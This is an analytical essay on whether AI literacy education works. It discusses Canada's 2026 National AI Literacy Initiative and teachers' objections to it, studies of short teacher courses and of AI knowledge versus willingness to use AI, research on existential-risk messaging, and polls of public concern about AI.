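The Canadian government made an argument similar to Scott's on 9 September 2026, when it launched a National AI Literacy Initiative with the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), one of the country's three national AI institutes. Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, told the launch audience that "education is the best hedge against change" (Cole, 2026, *Canada unveils national AI literacy initiative*). No public account of the initiative mentions Scott.

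The Canadian government is spending $13 million on its National AI Literacy Initiative. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's announcement, *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative* (2026), the programme should reach up to one million post-secondary students and more than 50,000 teachers and other educators from kindergarten to grade 12. Separate courses for students, educators and the general public cover how to use AI and risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

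If the whole budget went to the students and educators, it would come to about $12 each. That can pay for an online course, such as the three-hour one for students, but not for much individual teaching. Amii (2026) aims to reach 50,000 educators by 2031, about 12% of the 420,000 in Canada's public schools. Amii's group of colleges and universities already represents more than 900,000 students, so it may be able to meet the student target largely by offering them the course, though it's unclear how many will finish it.

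In October the Canadian Teachers' Federation (2026) objected that the initiative "puts adoption before safety". The federation had welcomed several parts of the national AI strategy in June and still welcomed federal investment in schools. But it complained, in French, that the course asks teachers to bring AI into class before anyone, including the government, can say whether the tools are safe or help children learn (Fédération canadienne des enseignantes et des enseignants, 2026).

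The first chapter leaves teachers to decide whether AI belongs in their classrooms, which tools are suitable and where to set limits. The federation replied that teachers can't reasonably judge the safety of complex systems that the developers themselves struggle to understand. It wanted the course to be more critical and cautious, and it wanted the government to make clear that technology companies are responsible for supplying ethical products. It also argued that AI changes too fast for any training to keep up. Scott also sees AI changing fast, but he concludes that people must learn about it to keep up at all.

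Amii's chief executive, Cam Linke, had made the case for the course a month earlier, so he was answering the general worry rather than the federation. When Cole asked him in a *Q&A* (2026) what would count as being AI literate, Linke said he wasn't sure he had a specific metric, "but the word we keep using is agency". He said people should have the agency to succeed, whether they are bringing AI into a classroom or dealing with it in their own lives. He added that Amii was working with people on their own goals, not telling everyone what to do.

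Linke's answer has the same weakness as Scott's. Without a measure of agency, Amii can't easily tell if a course has failed to give it to people. A teacher who has to choose a tool, but can't inspect it or make the company change it, has responsibility but very little control. The Canadian Teachers' Federation's *AI in K-12 Policy Brief* (2026) notes that Canada has no standards requiring companies to design AI products for schools with safety in mind. A course can't make up for the lack of those standards.

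Waiting for standards has a drawback too. Indra Kubicek, who runs the training charity Digital Moment, warns in Be Giant's *The case for urgently training 400,000 Canadian teachers on AI* that children are using AI before they know what it is. Their teachers have to deal with that now, whatever the government does about AI products.

The federation is right about product safety, which requires testing that no teacher has the time, access or expertise to do. Amii has the better case on teaching, because a teacher who knows a class is well placed to judge whether a tool is helping students learn or doing their work for them. The government could set safety standards and train teachers at the same time, and the training needn't involve any child using a chatbot. An academic named Dhuey told Global News in June that AI literacy in schools should be more about safety and why AI is biased than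 about "bringing AI bots" into class.

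## What studies show about AI training and public attitudes

There is no known evaluation of Scott's courses, so the evidence is indirect. Some studies look at similar teaching by other people, and others test a single step of his argument, such as whether people who know more about AI fear it less.

### Short courses for teachers

*Demystifying AI* (Bagiati, Urrea and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to Scott's plan for schools. It compared five free online professional development courses for working teachers, each roughly two to six hours long. The courses resemble the online training that the Canadian government now offers educators. WISE, an education initiative of Qatar Foundation, ran the study with two groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

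The teachers were volunteers from Colombia, Cyprus, Ghana, Greece, Qatar, Uganda and the United States. The researchers randomly assigned them to courses and surveyed them before and after. The first Greek group had 104 teachers, and 576 teachers in Colombia, Greece and Qatar answered a question about their preferred language. According to The Peninsula's *WISE policy dialogue explores AI readiness in classrooms through global research* (2026), WISE's research director put the combined total for this study and another at about 3,000.

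The control group also took an AI course, in which teachers explored lessons from a library called Day of AI on their own. The other four groups followed structured courses. This design can show whether one course works better than another, but not how much teachers, many of whom were probably trying chatbots anyway, would have changed without a course.

The table gives the percentage of teachers in each group before and after the courses.

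| | Familiar with generative AI | Comfortable writing prompts | Able to create teaching resources | Unfamiliar with machine learning or uncomfortable explaining it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 31 → 67 | 48 → 90 | 47 → 95 | 92 → 71 |
| Greece and Cyprus | 24 → 53 | 51 → 84 | 37 → 63 | 93 → 81 |
| Ghana | 25 → 65 | 51 → 84 | 52 → 76 | 95 → 85 |
| Uganda | 23 → 63 | 42 → 85 | 58 → 89 | 98 → 89 |
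| United States | 34 → 76 | 61 → 84 | 57 → 84 | 90 → 79 |
| Qatar | 19 → 42 | 40 → 71 | 45 → 78 | 89 → 67 |

Teachers' practical confidence rose by 23 to 48 percentage points, but after the courses at least two-thirds of teachers in every group still couldn't comfortably explain machine learning, the method by which AI systems learn from examples.

The surveys also included some factual questions, which are more revealing than the teachers' self-ratings. Many teachers in Ghana said they now understood bias in AI better, but their answers to questions about it did not measurably improve. The results in Uganda and Qatar were much the same. Most American teachers felt unable to explain machine learning, yet they generally answered questions about it correctly. Scott wants learners to gain a sense of agency, and these results suggest that a short course can give them that sense without adding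 much to their knowledge.

Dropout makes the gains harder to interpret. Depending on the course, only 40% to 58% of the teachers who started it reported finishing. The reasons teachers gave for not finishing included lack of time, unclear instructions and trouble with English.

Dropout can make a course look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 teachers start a course and 40 of them are already comfortable writing prompts. Half the teachers leave, including only 10 of the comfortable ones. Now 30 of the remaining 50 are comfortable, so the share has risen from 40% to 60% without anyone learning anything. Bagiati and colleagues don't make clear whether their "before" percentages leave out the teachers who later dropped out. Some of the gains are surely real, but some may only reflect who stayed.

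The same problem affects the comparison between courses. Day of AI, the control, lost the most teachers, but 53% of those who completed it reported growth in their personal learning, the highest share for any course. Its hands-on lessons may have taught more than the structured courses did, or perhaps only the keenest teachers finished it.

The researchers did not observe any classrooms. They planned a third survey for November 2025, and WISE's *AI in Schools Starts with Teachers* (2026), a page introducing a policy brief, confirms that they followed up with teachers after three months. It concludes that good short courses can build a foundation but "lasting impact requires more than one-off interventions". The follow-up also relies on teachers' own accounts.

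Course providers publish similar figures. Day of AI reports that 41% of teachers in its Brazilian programme were confident in their AI literacy before training and 92% afterwards, and presents the increase as a sign that the programme works. The programme may well work, but the WISE and MIT results are a good reason not to treat confidence as proof of knowledge.

Most teachers in the WISE and MIT study either kept the same opinion of AI in education or came to see it more favorably. The few who turned against it had often learned more about its limits or possible harms. The courses seem to have made teachers somewhat more favorable to AI but taught them little about how it works.

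### Knowledge of AI and willingness to use it

Across seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) generally found that people who know less about AI are keener on it. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked four groups, between 64% and 74% of each group predicted that people who know more about AI would be keener. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at the more knowledgeable customers.

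In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI, then rated how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments on a five-point scale, from not using it to handing in its text unchanged. Each extra correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, or about half a point for ten more correct answers. Late in the survey, 42% of the students failed an attention check, but excluding them didn't change the significance of the result.

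Three larger studies had similar results. Among 401 online workers, people with higher test scores had used AI tools less often in the previous six months. In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, higher scorers had a weaker preference for AI over a person on five tasks. In another online sample of 1,000 people, higher scorers were slightly less interested in AI products.

The statistics that Tully and colleagues report imply correlations between knowledge and willingness of about −0.23 for the students and −0.28, −0.32 and −0.07 for the three larger studies. A correlation of −1 would mean that willingness fell in an exact straight line as knowledge rose, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in willingness between people.

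The researchers also compared 27 countries and found that people were less receptive to AI where AI literacy was higher. A doubling of a country's literacy score was associated with a drop of about six percentage points in favourable answers, or just under four after adjusting for the country's level of development. This is the weakest of the studies because the "literacy" score was based on measures such as AI job titles, programming activity and online coursework, and a country can have many AI engineers even if its public knows very little about AI.

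Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to AI seeming magical to people who know little about it. Someone who doesn't know how a system judges whether a joke is funny may feel awe that it can, and awe makes people want to use it. Someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed. This explanation fits another result, from a survey of 1,006 people about different kinds of task. People who knew less about AI were more willing to use it for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as humour or emotion, but less willing to use it for other tasks.

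That reversal is encouraging for anyone who teaches AI literacy, because it suggests that knowledgeable people are choosy about AI, not simply put off by it. But the researchers measured people's preferences, so we can't tell from the study whether they chose well.

Scott argues that understanding AI calms people and prepares them to adapt, which usually involves using the technology. The study of 1,000 people gives some support to the first claim, which holds up a little better than the second. Those who knew more about AI were less afraid of its impact on humanity and thought it more capable. But the link with fear was weak, with an implied correlation of about −0.11, and being less afraid did not make these people keener to use AI.

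These findings about AI knowledge are correlations. The researchers tested what people already knew and did not teach them anything, so the studies don't show that a course would make people use AI less. People who know a lot about AI may also differ from others in their jobs, habits or trust in technology companies. In the study of 401 workers, allowing for general knowledge, readiness to adopt technology and desire for autonomy barely changed the result, but other differences could matter. In the study of 1,006 people, the researchers did control which kind of task people considered, so they can conclude that the task matters.

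If a course did have that effect, companies and teachers might judge it differently. Tully and colleagues warn companies that demystifying AI could make it less appealing, and Scott's lesson on pattern completion tries to demystify it. A company might see the lost appeal as a drawback, but a teacher who wants students to think before handing their homework to a chatbot would be pleased. The American Marketing Association acknowledges in *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) that promoting AI as magic may lead customers to overestimate it.

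### The longer argument about science and the public

Researchers have argued since the 1980s over whether people who understand science like it more. According to the deficit model, the public resists new technology mainly out of ignorance, so education should bring public opinion closer to that of experts.

In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) combined 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries. After allowing for other factors, they found a small positive correlation between knowing scientific facts and viewing science in general favourably. The correlation varied little between cultures. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) used a 2018 survey and found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries.

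The link between scientific knowledge and favourable attitudes is less dependable for particular technologies. Allum and colleagues describe British research in which people who knew more science were more favourable to science overall but less favourable to research on human embryos. In another study, of agricultural biotechnology, high levels of knowledge went with both very positive and very negative attitudes. Learning about a technology may therefore strengthen people's opinions of it without making them more favourable.

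Tully and colleagues' results conflict with this less than they seem to, because people can think well of a technology without wanting to use it. The more knowledgeable participants rated AI as more capable and more ethical, as one would expect from the research on science, but they didn't want it for certain jobs.

These findings are bad news for public education about AI only if its purpose is to win approval for the technology. A course that produced better-informed critics could still help society manage the risks.

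### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Scott's early warnings about superintelligence raise the question of whether talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants saw five headlines about either existential threats, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group that saw none.

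The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. These changes are modest, but random assignment makes it reasonable to say that the headlines caused them.

The results for immediate harms were mixed. In the second experiment, people who read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This looks like distraction, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. Their conclusion is fair, though the paper's title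 is more definite than the second experiment's result justifies.

In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. So Scott could probably have kept talking about superintelligence without distracting his audiences from concerns about their jobs. But Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization, and that concern rises more when people hear about employment, relationships and mental health. Scott's move towards work and daily life is consistent with that argument, whatever his reasons for it.

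### Public concern in 2026

Many Americans are already worried about the pace of AI development. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC from 24 to 28 September 2026. In that survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar figure, 63%, from February.

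Question wording affects such results, so Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the research publication Our World in Data. All five found more negative views than positive ones. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle answer. In Gallup's survey, too, only 9% chose the positive answer.

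Very few of these people can have taken a course on AI, and many say they don't know much about it. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 34% of adults said they knew "just some" about AI and 19% "hardly anything", almost the same shares as a year earlier. If those shares still held in September, when 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, at least a sixth of adults held that view and also thought they knew little about AI.

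Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries that Gallup polled, although people in Western countries were often worried. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that adults with positive feelings outnumbered those with negative ones in 34 of the 37. Knowledge of AI might explain part of the difference between countries, but so might incomes, news coverage or trust in government.

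Attitudes toward AI differ by political party in the United States. In the AP-NORC survey, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious. Differences in AI literacy are unlikely to explain gaps that large.

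The polls provide much less evidence about whether people can judge policy. Eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. The survey also asked about promoting innovation, and people could call both very important without saying which should come first when they conflict. A regulator deciding whether to delay a new model has to make that choice. Legislators also can't tell from the answer "too fast" what to slow down, since one person may be thinking of layoffs and another of extinction.

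The polls weaken one possible reason for teaching the public about AI, that people must learn about the dangers before they will care, because most Americans already seem to care. But 39% told AP-NORC that neither party would do a good job of handling AI, which suggests that many lack someone they trust to act.

### What it would take to test the effect on risk

None of these studies measured whether anything became safer. Researchers could test this fairly easily for everyday risks. A school district could train a randomly chosen half of its schools this year and the rest next year. Observers could then count how often teachers in each half put students' personal details into a chatbot or missed a false answer that the researchers had planted. This would test what teachers do, which the before-and-after surveys can't.

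Measuring the effect on voters would be harder, but possible. Researchers could give a course to a random half of a large sample and later ask everyone to judge the same AI bill, with its costs set out. Hoes and Gilardi used random assignment in much the same way, but with headlines, which take a minute to read and whose effects may fade quickly. The follow-up for a course would need to come months later. Unlike a poll or a correlation, such an experiment would show whether teaching changes how people judge a policy, though not whether legislators then listen to them.

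No experiment can test the largest claim, that an educated public would help society control the most dangerous AI systems, because nobody can randomly choose which countries educate their citizens about AI. Researchers could compare countries that run AI literacy programmes with countries that don't. But those countries would also differ in wealth, politics and the number of AI companies they regulate, and only a few governments have a leading AI company to regulate.
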